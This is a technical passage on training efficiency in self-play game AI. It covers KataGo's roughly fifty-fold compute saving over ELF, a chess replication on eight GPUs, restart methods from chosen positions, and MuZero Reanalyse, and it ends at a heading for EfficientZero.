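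The factor also depends on the playing strength at which it is measured. When Wu announced KataGo's first run in February 2019, its advantage over Leela Zero was roughly 30-fold at the level of a very strong amateur but only about 5-fold at the level of a strong professional. Secondary accounts vary too. In Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts KataGo's reduction at 40-fold.

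### Fewer games, and cheaper ones

KataGo played 4.2 million games, roughly a quarter as many as ELF, which played about 17 million up to its final network and about 20 million in its whole run. If total compute fell by a factor of 50 and the number of games by a factor of 4, compute per game must have fallen by a factor of about 12.

Most of that comes from shallower searches. KataGo mixed fast and full searches, averaging 225 playouts a move for the first two days and (1,000 + 3 × 200) / 4 = 400 after that, compared with ELF's 1,600. The small early networks reduced the average compute per playout by a further factor of about 1.6. Longer games offset part of these savings, because KataGo played to the end whereas ELF resigned.

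Counting samples as recorded positions rather than games, KataGo used roughly 10 to 14 times fewer than ELF. KataGo recorded 241 million positions. ELF recorded every position it searched, and Tian and colleagues give its speed as roughly one move per second on each GPU, which implies about 2.4 billion positions up to the final network. If its games averaged 200 moves, the total would be 3.4 billion.

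| Quantity | ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 17 million | 4.2 million | 4 |
| Positions played | 2.4 to 3.4 billion | about 1 billion | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Positions recorded (samples) | 2.4 to 3.4 billion | 241 million | 10 to 14 |
| Playouts per move | 1,600 | 225, later 400 | 7, later 4 |
| Playouts per sample | 1,600 | 900, later 1,600 | 1.8, later 1 |
| Average compute per evaluation | 100% | 60% to 65% | 1.6 |
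| Positions used in training, counting repeats | 2.6 billion | 0.95 billion | 2.8 |
| Self-play compute | | | about 50 |

KataGo therefore needed 10 to 14 times fewer samples than ELF and about 50 times less compute. After the second day, each KataGo sample took as many playouts as an ELF sample, counting the searches on unrecorded turns. Nearly all of the saving in playouts thus came from needing fewer samples, and the rest of the saving in compute came from using less compute per playout.

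The smaller networks account for part of this reduction. Multiplying the sample saving by the small saving in average playouts per sample and by 1.6 gives a total of about 17 to 24. The remainder comes largely from playouts that needed no new evaluation. KataGo's settings imply the equivalent of about 4.5 billion full-sized evaluations by day 1.75, but Wu counted only 2.5 billion evaluations made by about day 2. KataGo stores the network's outputs and reuses them when a later search returns to the same position, which Wu told Wang and colleagues typically saves 20% to 50% of a search. It also searches less in games that are already decided. After allowing for the 20% that Wu had already taken off ELF's total, this adds a factor of at least 1.4 and raises the product to at least 25 to 35. The remaining gap is not surprising, because ELF's game length is known only roughly.

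KataGo recorded at least 10 times fewer self-play positions than ELF, partly because it trained on each position about four times and ELF about once. Counting repeats, KataGo trained on only 2.8 times fewer positions. The extra repeats added little compute.

A similar comparison with AlphaZero depends on which of its published figures one uses. The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues gives 21 million games and 34 hours for Go. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the version published a year later gives 140 million games and 13 days, with the same 700,000 updates, and asked whether this was a typing error. It probably was not, since DeepMind (2018) also gives 13 days, and says that AlphaZero took 30 hours, rather than the preprint's 8, to overtake the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. Both pairs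 of figures also imply plausible game lengths. At 200 milliseconds a move on 5,000 chips, 21 million games in 34 hours would average about 146 moves, and 140 million games in 13 days about 200 moves. A second, longer run would explain the different figures.

KataGo thus played either 5 or 33 times fewer games than AlphaZero, depending on which AlphaZero run is counted. AlphaZero's chip total is also uncertain, at 19 chip-years for the preprint's run and 178 for the later one. Wu's figure of 41 chip-years matches neither run and corresponds to about three days of training. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's Go network, so nobody has been able to check whether KataGo reached the same strength. The comparison with ELF is much more reliable because anyone can download both programs and play them against each other.

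### How much the techniques explain

The six factors from Wu's ablation runs multiply to about 9.1. The four that Wu classes as general (mixed searches, forced exploration with pruning, global pooling, and predicting the opponent's reply) account for a factor of 3.6, and the two Go-specific ones (ownership and score targets, and special inputs with endgame shortcuts) account for 2.6. Ownership and score targets are arguably general too, because predicting the parts of a result could work in other domains. Counting them that way changes the split to 5.9 and 1.55.

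Dividing 50 by 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5. The ablations did not measure several differences between KataGo and ELF. All the ablation runs started with small networks and reused stored evaluations, so the 9.1 excludes those two savings, which were perhaps 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold. It also excludes the heavier reuse of positions in training. The deepest fixed search Wu tested was 600 playouts a move. ELF used 1,600, the same as AlphaGo Zero and twice as many as AlphaZero, and part of KataGo's advantage may be that ELF searched more deeply than it needed to.

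Wu thinks infrastructure and implementation explain some of the rest of the saving. ELF ran 32 self-play processes on each GPU to keep it busy, and a game took around an hour. New networks arrived every 10 to 15 minutes, so several successive networks played different parts of the same game. Tian and colleagues tested the effect of this mixing and found it mild. KataGo's smaller cluster had less need for such compromises, but measuring their effect would require replicating ELF at full scale, which Wu did not have the resources to do.

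The 9.1 is uncertain because multiplying factors measured by removing one component at a time doesn't necessarily give the combined gain. Suppose either of two techniques alone would double efficiency, but both together raise it only by a factor of 2.2 because they solve the same problem. Removing either one then reduces efficiency by a factor of just 1.1, and the product of the two factors is 1.21 rather than 2.2. This could well apply to KataGo's mixed searches and ownership targets, since both make up for the scarcity of game results. The product can also be too high. If two techniques do nothing alone but double efficiency together, removing either one halves efficiency, and the product is 4 when the true gain is 2.

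Wu does not report a run with all six components removed, which would have measured their joint effect. Wu suspects that the individual factors are too low. If so, the joint factor is above 9.1 and less of the fifty-fold saving is unexplained. This is plausible, but it requires extrapolating from networks far weaker than ELF to the level at which KataGo saved a factor of 50.

### What equal Elo leaves out

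All of these comparisons measure strength as Elo against programs that learned by self-play and search in much the same way as KataGo. Wang and colleagues showed that this measure can miss large weaknesses. They trained an adversary, a small network that plays only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns from its own moves in those games. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo network that was far stronger than the 2019 one and searched 4,096 positions a move, yet amateur players beat the adversary easily. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

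KataGo's efficiency gains don't appear to have caused this weakness. The same adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF and 6.1% against Leela Zero without training against either, and people who learned its trick have beaten both programs. The factor of 50 is therefore still a fair comparison between programs that share the flaw, but it doesn't measure the compute needed to train a program without it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that expose the weakness, and the adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer network with a shallow search. After the adversary was trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against that network when the network searched 4,096 positions a move.

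Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they first attacked took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days and 56.6 million games to train, compared with 513 GPU-days and 4.2 million games for the 2019 run. That is 31 times the 2019 compute and about 60% of ELF's, with roughly three times as many games as ELF. Searches had also grown deeper. With caps of 1,500 and 250, each recorded position took about 2,250 playouts, more than in ELF.

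KataGo's developers used the saving to train a stronger program. The third run, which ended in June 2020, took 6,730 GPU-days, and the KataGo project rates its final network about 1,000 Elo above the best of the 2019 run. The third run passed the 2019 run's strength in fewer than 400 GPU-days, so about 95% of its compute went into improving beyond that level.

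## Self-play chess on one eight-GPU machine: which savings carried over from Go

Wu tested KataGo's changes only in Go. In September 2026, Braun published a study that tried most of them in chess, on one rented machine with eight consumer GPUs. The run started from random weights, lasted 2.5 days and cost $43.20 in rent, not counting the experiments that led to the final design. It produced a network of 6.32 million parameters from 3.25 million games, which averaged about 104 moves, counting White's and Black's separately. The games yielded 209 million samples, close to the 241 million of KataGo's 2019 run. Braun estimates that the run used about 100 billion playouts, assuming an average of 500 new playouts per sample.

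### What the rating measures

Braun rates the final network at 3,251 Elo when it searches 100,000 playouts a move. The rating comes from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, which could examine only a fixed number of positions (*nodes*) per move. Each node limit has its own rating R, and a score of s against it gives the network a rating of

R + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

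The network scored 53% against Stockfish at 200,000 nodes. That opponent has a rating of 3,230, so the network gets 3,251.

Braun read the opponents' ratings off a graph in Meloni (2021), *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. Meloni tied the scale to Fruit 2.2.1, an older engine rated 2,830 on a long-running list of computer ratings, and then played Stockfish against Fruit and against itself at different node limits. Braun's error margins, about 45 Elo either way, cover only the luck in 100 games, not any error in this scale. Braun played two opponents at each search depth, which allows a rough check of the scale. If it were exact, the results against both would imply the same rating.

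| Playouts per move | Rating from the weaker opponent | Rating from the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | 1,717 |
| 100 | 2,328 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,823 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,068 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,247 | 3,251 |

The two agree well at the top but disagree by more than 100 Elo at shallow depths. Their agreement does not rule out an error that shifted the whole scale.

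The ladder is good enough to show that the network plays very strong chess and gains from deeper search, but not that it matches Stockfish given equal time. Braun estimates that 100,000 playouts take about 3.5 seconds on a GPU, while Stockfish needs only a fraction of a second for its 200,000 nodes. On the same scale, Stockfish gains about another 400 Elo as its node limit rises. Meloni also rated Lc0, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, at around 3,000 with 100 nodes a move. Braun's network needs between 1,000 and 10,000 playouts to reach that level, although Lc0 uses a larger network.

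Braun did not train a plain AlphaZero system to the same strength, so the study has no overall figure to compare with KataGo's factor of 50. It is more useful for its tests of individual techniques, several of which failed.

### Why fast and full searches did not pay

Braun's version of KataGo's fast and full searches gave a quarter of moves 600 playouts and the rest 150. The fast searches then took

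(0.75 × 150) / (0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 150) = 42.9%

of the search, on positions that Braun left out of the main training data. The equivalent share in KataGo's first two days was a third. In Go, the extra finished games justify this. Braun argues that chess games are shorter and their outcomes often clearer, and the network was already learning to predict them. Extra results were therefore worth less, and the system gave up policy targets to get them.

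The mixture also left the GPUs underused. They evaluate positions from many games together, in batches of up to 320. In a test with 512 games, the fast searches finished first and left about 128 games still searching, which filled only 86 of the 320 places. Allowing each search to request four evaluations at once raised the average batch to about 268 and the speed by about 20%. But such a search chooses some playouts before it has the results of others. With 1,000 playouts a move, the loss of strength was too small to measure reliably, but with 100, sixteen simultaneous requests lowered strength by about 235 Elo.

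Braun bases the case against the mixture on these measurements and the argument about game length, not on a matched training run. Results from Connect Four, where a game lasts at most 42 moves, complicate that argument. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, found that mixing fast and full searches sped up learning there, as did KataGo's forced playouts with pruning. However, they measured progress per 4,096 new samples, so their results don't account for playouts spent on unrecorded positions. The mixture may have saved samples in Connect Four without saving compute.

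Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson (2023), in *Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents*, counted playouts instead. They compared several ways of speeding up training in Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game played with pawns on a chessboard, and report that their schedule beat the others, including KataGo's mixture. Early in training, their schedule gives opening moves few playouts (as few as 20 in Connect Four) and late moves up to the full 600. It then extends the deep searches back towards the opening. Training weights each position in proportion to its playouts. The idea is that a search near the end of a game can reach finished positions, so its targets are accurate even when the network is still poor.

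An earlier version of Braun's system did the opposite. To save compute, it used shallow searches late in long games and excluded those positions from training. The network then failed to learn how to convert winning positions, and at the worst stage 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit. These games had no result, so the system labelled all their positions with the value from a recent shallow search. Such labels reached 36% to 38% of new samples and made the network worse at finishing games. Braun restored full searches in the endgame and added one at the length limit. Conversion recovered, though other simultaneous changes may have contributed.

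### Better search targets, weaker players

With the chess network held fixed, each doubling of search playouts added about 81 Elo. Searches of 600 playouts chose the same best move as searches of 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions, which suggested that some positions needed more search and that less would be enough for others.

Braun therefore trained an extra network output to predict how much the policy from each of several numbers of playouts would differ from a deep search's policy. An allocator used these predictions to divide playouts among positions. This brought the policies closer to those of deep search, as intended. With 3.3% fewer playouts, they matched deep search about as well as policies from an even allocation with 18% more. But the networks trained on the allocator's policies ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than those trained without it.

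The likely reason is the policy loss, which changes the network's score for each move in proportion to π − p, the difference between the search's probability and the network's own. The allocator saved playouts on positions where it predicted that deep search would agree with the network. More than a third of positions received about 36% of the usual playouts on average, and almost 9% received an eighth. After such short searches, π stays close to p, so each of these samples changes the network very little but takes up as much of the training as any other. Braun offers this as one explanation and did not test it separately, for example by giving these samples less weight. It fits Wu's argument that the best distribution of playouts for playing may not be the best one for training.

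Training without any search is possible if the targets come from somewhere else. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the value Q of every legal move directly. The new probability of a move is proportional to

exp((Q + β log π) / (α + β))

where π here is the current policy, β keeps the new policy close to it and α keeps the policy varied enough to explore. Choosing a move therefore takes no tree search. They report up to four times the training efficiency of existing methods on five small games, including 9×9 Go and chess on a 5×5 board. They did not test a game as large as full chess.

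### Saving playouts without saving time

Braun last tried a learned rule that ended a search early when more playouts seemed unlikely to help. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) had used a similar idea to make a program for NoGo, a variant of Go without captures, 2.5 times faster at about the same win rate. Braun compared runs that started from the same network, optimizer state and stored positions. The most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the search but sped up training cycles by only about 3%. Any difference in strength was too small to detect, with standard errors of about 10 Elo. At the rate the network was improving, the time saved over three hours was worth about 1 Elo.

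The time saved by skipping a playout depends on the *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines when the whole job finishes. In a match, a program can't move until its search ends, so a shorter search means a faster move. In Braun's system, self-play and training run at the same time on the same GPUs, and each training block has to wait for its 256,000 new positions. Braun tested how many of the 32 self-play processes to keep running during a block. The following breakdown is based on the training speeds and estimated cycle times.

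| Self-play processes running during training | Training block | Further wait for new positions | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 s | 69 s | 117 s |
| 16 | 60 s | 53 s | 113 s |
| 32 | 111 s | none | 111 s |

With all 32 running, self-play supplies the next block's positions in about 102 seconds, before training has finished. Training then sets the pace, and skipping playouts helps only by leaving more of the GPUs free for it. With 16 running, the system waits 53 seconds for positions after each block. Cutting the search by 14% should shorten that wait by about 14 seconds, or an eighth of the cycle.

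Braun attributes the small gain to overlap between self-play and training. If the test used the final schedule, which keeps 16 processes running, overlap explains only part of the result. The test may have had more overlap than that schedule, or the stopping rule may have lost time to its own calculations and to smaller batches. The 3% gain is for one arrangement of work, and a system with separate machines for self-play might gain more.

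The two percentages also measure different things. The rule saved about 14% of self-play compute counted in network evaluations, but about 3% counted in GPU-hours, which is what Braun paid for. The two ways of counting gave nearly the same ratio for KataGo and ELF, but here the savings differ by a factor of almost five.

### Which KataGo techniques stayed

| KataGo technique | Outcome in the chess system | Evidence |
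|---|---|---|
| Fast and full searches | Dropped | Measurements of search and batching, no matched training run |
| Reusing stored evaluations | Dropped | Fewer than 1% of evaluations reused |
| Replacing a network when the larger one's loss catches up | Changed to a test by matches | The loss test promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker |
| Starting with a small network | Kept | Worked repeatedly, no comparison at equal compute |
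| Global pooling | Kept | Seemed to learn faster, but the results no longer exist |
| Forced playouts with pruning | Kept | No separate measurement |
| Predicting the next move's search policy | Kept | No long matched test |
| Training more often on positions where search changed the policy | Kept | No separate measurement |

Reusing stored evaluations saves computation in KataGo, but it slightly slowed self-play in Braun's chess program. The store found a match 0.97% of the time. Different move orders in chess often lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but the positions can still differ in castling rights, in the count towards the fifty-move draw, or in which earlier positions would count as repetitions. The network receives this information, so Braun could reuse an evaluation only if all of it matched. The program also keeps much of the search tree after each move, which already provided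 part of the saving.

The loss test failed because the larger network received extra training on the same stored positions while it caught up, which partly explained its lower loss. Under the new rule, a larger network has to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches before it takes over.

The clearest measured gains came from software. A faster inference engine raised the rate of network evaluations by a factor of 1.86, and preparing work for the GPUs more efficiently raised search speed by 20.5%. Eight-bit arithmetic added another 14% for the small network and 39% for the larger one. These changes make each playout faster but don't improve sample efficiency. Braun also found a policy output that fitted stored search results better with about a tenth of the parameters, though it was slightly slower. Most component tests used a single run, a short continuation or a fixed set of stored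 positions, and Braun does not claim a separate gain in final strength for each part.

### Starting games from chosen positions

About half of Braun's games start from positions saved during earlier games, where the search had found a plausible move that the system did not play. The system favours positions where search substantially changed the network's value estimate. Braun did not measure the effect of these restarts, but two other groups have tested the idea in smaller games.

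Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions that occurred in games or, in another version, positions that the search examined. In 9×9 Go, the best settings started 10% of games from the empty board and the rest from positions drawn uniformly at random from the archive. Everything after the start works as in AlphaZero. Games that begin partway through finish sooner, so 4,096 samples came from more than 147 games instead of about 75. The value network therefore had about twice as many independent results to learn from. It also trained on more late positions, which ordinary games often end before reaching.

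Each method had 30 training runs. In 9×9 Go, the versions of Go-Exploit scored 75% to 80% against AlphaZero after 300 training steps and 64% to 67% after 900. In Connect Four, they scored 48% to 58% after 300 steps and 59% to 64% after 600. Their value predictions were also more accurate in games played from the normal starting position, even though they had trained on few such games. All methods used the same number of playouts per move, so when the version that archives played positions needs fewer samples, its self-play compute falls by about the same proportion. The version that archives searched positions also needs separate games to fill its archive, which used 50 processes in addition to the 700 for training games. It had no clear advantage in Go.

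Drawing positions at random works less well once the network handles most of them correctly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose positions by their *regret*, which measures how wrong the search's values were from that point to the end of the game:

R(s_t) = (1 / (T − t)) × Σ (V(s_i) − z)²

Here T is the end of the game, V(s_i) is the search's value for the move played at position i, z is the result, and the sum runs from position t onward. Suppose a player loses (z = −1) after the search gave values of 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.9 over the last four positions, all from that player's side. The squared errors are 3.24, 2.56, 0.25 and 0.01. Regret is about 1.5 at the first of these positions and 0.13 at the third, so the method would prioritize restarting from the first.

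The formula needs a finished game, but many useful positions appear only inside the search. Tsai and colleagues therefore added an output that ranks positions by expected regret. Predicting the regret itself worked less well, because most positions have almost none and a position's regret falls once the system trains on it. After each game, the highest-ranked position is considered for a buffer of 100. Half of new games start from a buffered position, chosen with probability proportional to R¹⁰, so a position with twice the regret is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the system averages the position's old and new regret.

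After equal numbers of samples, the method finished 76 Elo ahead of AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, 70 in 10×10 Othello and 84 in 11×11 Hex. It finished ahead of Go-Exploit by 96, 50 and 122 Elo in the same three games. By these ratings, Go-Exploit finished behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex, which seems to contradict Trudeau and Bowling's results. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. Trudeau and Bowling's Go runs used about 3.7 million samples, while Tsai and colleagues' used 48 million. In the longer runs, Go-Exploit led early but then lost its advantage.

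With the small networks in these runs, the extra outputs made each round of training take 1.25 times as long as AlphaZero's, so the lead of about 77 Elo at equal samples would be smaller at equal compute. With a 15-block network, the overhead was only about 3%. To test whether the method still helps late in training, Tsai and colleagues started with a network of that size that had already taken 1,060 GPU-hours to train and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After roughly 100 more GPU-hours, regret-guided restarts raised this to 78.2%, a gain of about 80 Elo. AlphaZero reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%, both within the margin of error of no improvement. Regret-guided restarts also needed some additional games beforehand to train the regret outputs and fill the buffer. Even so, this is better evidence of a compute saving than the runs from scratch,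 because AlphaZero and Go-Exploit gained almost nothing from the same further training.

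## MuZero Reanalyse: new training targets from old games

*Reanalyse* searches stored positions again with the current network and trains on the results, so an agent can keep learning from games it played long ago. Go-Exploit, by contrast, plays new games from stored positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced Reanalyse in 2019 as a variant of MuZero for small amounts of data. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) tested how much an agent could learn from a given amount of play using Reanalyse.

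### Searching a stored position again

For each step it plays, MuZero stores the screen image, the action, the reward and the result of its search. Only the search result goes out of date, because the network that guided the search keeps improving.

Reanalyse therefore reruns MuZero's usual 50-playout search from the stored images, using the latest network. The share of search visits each action receives becomes the new policy target. Reanalyse keeps the recorded action and reward instead of choosing a new action, then searches from the next recorded step.

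The value target is part old and part new:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γ u_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1} u_{t+n} + γⁿ v_{t+n}

The u terms are the recorded rewards of the next n steps, and v is a new estimate of the value of the position reached after them. The factor γ, 0.997 in Atari, makes later rewards count slightly less. The new search can provide v, but in the Atari runs it came from a *target network*, a recent copy of the network's weights, which needs only one evaluation.

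Suppose that at one step of Ms. Pac-Man, an early version of the agent used 30 of its 50 playouts to explore going left and 15 to explore going right. It went left, collected 0, 10, 10, 0 and 50 points over the next five steps, and estimated the value of the position it then reached at 200. The stored targets are 60% left, 30% right and a value of about 266. Much later, a new search from the same step with the current network uses 42 of its 50 playouts to explore going right. The network now estimates the value of the position five steps on at 400. The new targets are 84% right and a value of about 463, which still includes 69 from the recorded rewards.

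Ordinary replay, as in KataGo, would make several updates towards the old target of 60%, whereas Reanalyse produces several targets for the same position. The two methods work independently, and Schrittwieser and colleagues combined them in all their 2021 experiments.

### The 2019 settings

The first version changed several things at once, mainly to use each sample more often without overfitting the value estimate.

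| Setting or result | MuZero | MuZero Reanalyse |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 20 billion | 200 million |
| Updates with a freshly searched policy target | none | 80% |
| Training samples drawn per state | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Recorded rewards in the value target (n) | 10 | 5 |
| Weight of the value loss | 1 | 0.25 |
| Updates and training time | 1 million, 12 hours | 1 million, 12 hours |
| Median human-normalised score, 57 games | 2,041.1% | 731.1% |
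| Mean human-normalised score, 57 games | 4,999.2% | 2,168.9% |

With 200 million frames, the Reanalyse agent had a median score of 731% in Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison. The best earlier agent had a median of 431% with the same number of frames, so this was a large advance in sample efficiency. The Reanalyse agent used a hundredth as many frames as ordinary MuZero, but it trained for the same 12 hours and scored much lower. Because so many settings differ, we can't tell from the comparison how much the repeated searches contributed.

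The reported sampling rates are also hard to reconcile with the size of the runs. A million updates on batches of 1,024 use about a billion training samples. That is 0.2 samples per step in the large run, which had 5 billion steps, and 20 per step in the small run, which had 50 million, so reuse of real play probably rose by more than the table suggests. One possible explanation is that the figure of 2.0 counts each re-searched copy of a position as a separate state.

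### Why old play can bias the value target

An older and usually weaker agent chose the actions that follow a stored position. These actions don't affect the policy target, which depends only on the position and the new search. But the value target includes the rewards they earned and an estimate v of the position they led to. In the example, the current agent would go right, but the value target describes what happened after the old agent went left. If the old agent had run into a ghost two steps later, the network would learn to undervalue a position that it can now handle. Reducing n from 10 to 5 leaves fewer old decisions in the target.

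Reward predictions are safer, because the recorded reward is correct for the recorded action whichever policy chose it, but the model learns nothing about actions that no policy tried. Some bias can also reach the policy indirectly, because the search relies on the network's value estimates, which become distorted when the network trains on biased value targets.

The bias disappears with n = 0, when the network trains towards the value from the new search and ignores the recorded rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this with 20 million frames and a Reanalyse fraction of 99.5%, so almost all the data was old. Over 57 games, n = 0 had a median score of 115.3% and a mean of 385.8%, compared with 126.6% and 450.6% for n = 5. Using the recorded rewards evidently helped more than the resulting bias hurt. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that relying immediately on the network's own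 estimates introduces a larger bias. EfficientZero later added a correction for stale value targets.

### The same compute with less play

In their main 2021 experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues varied only the Reanalyse fraction. They held constant the number of updates and the total number of searches, including both those that chose new actions and those that refreshed old targets. A higher fraction therefore meant fewer new frames.

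| Reanalyse fraction | Frames per game | Environment steps | Searches per step, on average | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 2 billion | 500 million | 2 | 1,331.7% | 4,094.4% |
| 95.0% | 200 million | 50 million | 20 | 1,006.4% | 2,856.2% |
| 99.5% | 20 million | 5 million | 200 | 126.6% | 450.6% |

The step and search columns are calculated from the other figures. In the first run, 500 million steps supplied half the targets, so the run made about a billion searches. The other two runs have the same total. With 50 playouts per search, each run made about 50 billion playouts per game.

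Only the emulator's computation varied. At the 6,000 frames a second reported in 2012, one emulator takes almost four days to produce 2 billion frames and less than an hour to produce 20 million. Even four days on an ordinary processor is little computation compared with the rest of a run, which takes about a week on a V100 GPU.

Reanalyse thus shifts compute from playing new moves to searching old positions again. Searching an old position takes as much compute as searching for a new move, but yields no new position or reward. At equal compute, the runs with fewer frames scored lower. The first tenfold cut in frames lowered the median score by 24%, and the second lowered it by a further 87%. The setting in the top row is better when a fast emulator is freely available, while those in the lower rows are useful when new steps are expensive or limited.

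The experiment doesn't give a sample-efficiency or compute-efficiency factor, because both are defined at a fixed score and no two runs reached the same score. The table also has no run without Reanalyse, which would have used 4 billion frames, so a moderate amount of repeated search might still be better than none. On Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose by roughly equal amounts with each multiplication of the data, but the median over all games rose by 880 points with the first tenfold increase and 325 with the second.

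Two other changes, a redesigned network and a switch to the Adam optimizer, raised the median score from 692.9% to 1,006.4% with the same 200 million frames of play. The 2021 runs also used 12 TPU chips per game for about 12 hours, while the 2019 runs used 40 for the same time. Better software may explain part of this reduction in hardware.

### Learning without playing

At a Reanalyse fraction of 100%, the agent never plays during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this version MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on 46 Atari games, using 200 million stored frames per game from DQN, an earlier agent that doesn't search. The median score was 265.3% and the mean 595.5%. The per-game scores show that 100% here is the level of the DQN agent that supplied the data, rather than the human tester's level used in the figures above. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games.

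This setting also tests the new policy targets more cleanly, because every method learns from the same frames. When the network learned to imitate DQN's recorded actions, its median was 169.7%, even though it still searched when playing. When the same network learned from the new search results instead, its median was 265.3%. This required no additional samples, but it did require a 50-playout search for each target.

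A full tree search may not be necessary to get good targets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, looked only one step ahead. Their new probability for an action a is proportional to

π(a) × exp(r + γ v′ − v)

where π(a) is the current probability, v is the value of the present position, and r and v′ are the model's predictions of the reward and the next position's value. They argue that with stored data alone, a deep search soon reaches positions unlike any in the data, where the model's errors build up from step to step. On the offline Atari benchmark, their method scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%, averaged over the middle half of the results. It reached 150% in 1 hour instead of 17.8 on the same hardware. Part of the gain may come from another change, a loss term that keeps the policy close to recorded actions the model rates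 as better than average. Whatever the split, a method that used the same samples as Reanalyse needed about one-eighteenth of the time.

### Were the small runs badly tuned?

All three runs in the scaling experiment used the same hyperparameters. The smallest run used about 200 training samples from each recorded step, and a large network might have memorised so little data. If so, a smaller network or fewer updates might have scored higher, possibly with less compute.

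Such overfitting occurred in simulated control tasks. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, a network trained on only 40 recorded episodes scored 605 out of 1,000 with layers 32 units wide, and 259 with layers 512 units wide. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that an earlier checkpoint was much better than the final one for this task. The 2019 version had also needed a lower weight on the value loss to prevent overfitting.

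The offline Atari results suggest that memorisation was not the main problem at 20 million frames. MuZero Unplugged learned five of the games from subsets of DQN's data, without separate tuning.

| Game | 2 million frames | 20 million frames | 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 27,221 | 40,554 | 34,674 |
| Breakout | 252 | 486 | 582 |
| Pong | −16 | 16 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 6,953 | 16,818 | 14,943 |
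| Seaquest | 4,964 | 8,556 | 8,412 |

The agent did better with 20 million frames than with 200 million in three of the five games. When the agent collected its own data, the same tenfold difference changed the median score by a factor of eight. This is probably because an agent limited to 5 million steps of its own mostly sees positions that a weak player reaches, and searching them again doesn't take it to new ones.

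A comparison at equal numbers of frames supports this. On the 44 of the 46 offline games that have human reference scores, MuZero Unplugged has a median human-normalized score of about 340%, while the agent that played its own 200 million frames has about 1,650%. Both made a million updates with the same algorithm, but the second agent could try the actions it currently rated highly and learn from the results. The value of a frame therefore depends on which agent collected it, and Reanalyse can't make up for frames that were never collected.

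Tuning each run separately would probably narrow the gaps between the three. EfficientZero, with a much smaller network and several other changes, later reached a similar median on a different selection of games with far less data, so 126.6% is not the highest median possible with 20 million frames. But tuning could also help the larger runs, and the differences are big enough that the order would most likely stay the same.

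### Reducing the compute for repeated search

Searching less deeply reduces the compute Reanalyse needs. In ordinary play, MuZero learned Ms. Pac-Man well with only 6 playouts per move, though it scored much higher with more. But Liu and colleagues found that MuZero Unplugged failed to learn when they cut the number of playouts too far.

*ReZero* (Xuan, Niu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the searches but shortens each one. It works through a recorded stretch of play from the last step to the first, so when it searches step t, it already has a searched value for step t + 1, where the recorded action leads. Any playout that picks this action can stop at once and use that value. If 30 of 50 playouts pick it, only the other 20 explore the tree. The method also refreshes the whole replay buffer at intervals, in large batches, instead of searching before every update. During play, it chooses actions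 from the network's policy without searching. The paper reports much faster training on Atari, control tasks and board games, with about the same sample efficiency as before.

In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, researchers have cut the number of refreshed targets much further. The agent in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) plans again for 20 stored samples after every 10 updates. Each update trains on 256 samples, so the new plans amount to 0.8% of the samples used, compared with a typical 99% in earlier systems. Replanning adds 10% to 20% to the training time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes the same technique, in which the refreshed targets go back into the replay buffer so that later updates can reuse them.

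Even this small amount of refreshing may be unnecessary. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, the agent in *GEM-MPC* (2026) scored 762.5 without refreshing old targets, while a rival agent that did refresh them scored 728.0. The *GEM-MPC* agent trained in 9.2 hours and the rival in 14.0. The agents also used different planners and learned from their plans in different ways, so the result doesn't isolate the value of refreshing targets.

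In chess, a new game takes hardly any compute beyond its searches, and it supplies new positions and a new result as well as policy targets. Braun included a limited form of reanalysis in an early version of the chess system but dropped it when redesigning the replay buffer. Braun had not compared its benefit with that of spending the same compute on self-play. Sending new networks to self-play more often also makes the targets fresher. Braun tried sending them every 100 updates, but saving, exporting and checking them took too much time, so the final system sends them every 500.

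## EfficientZero: Atari from two hours of play

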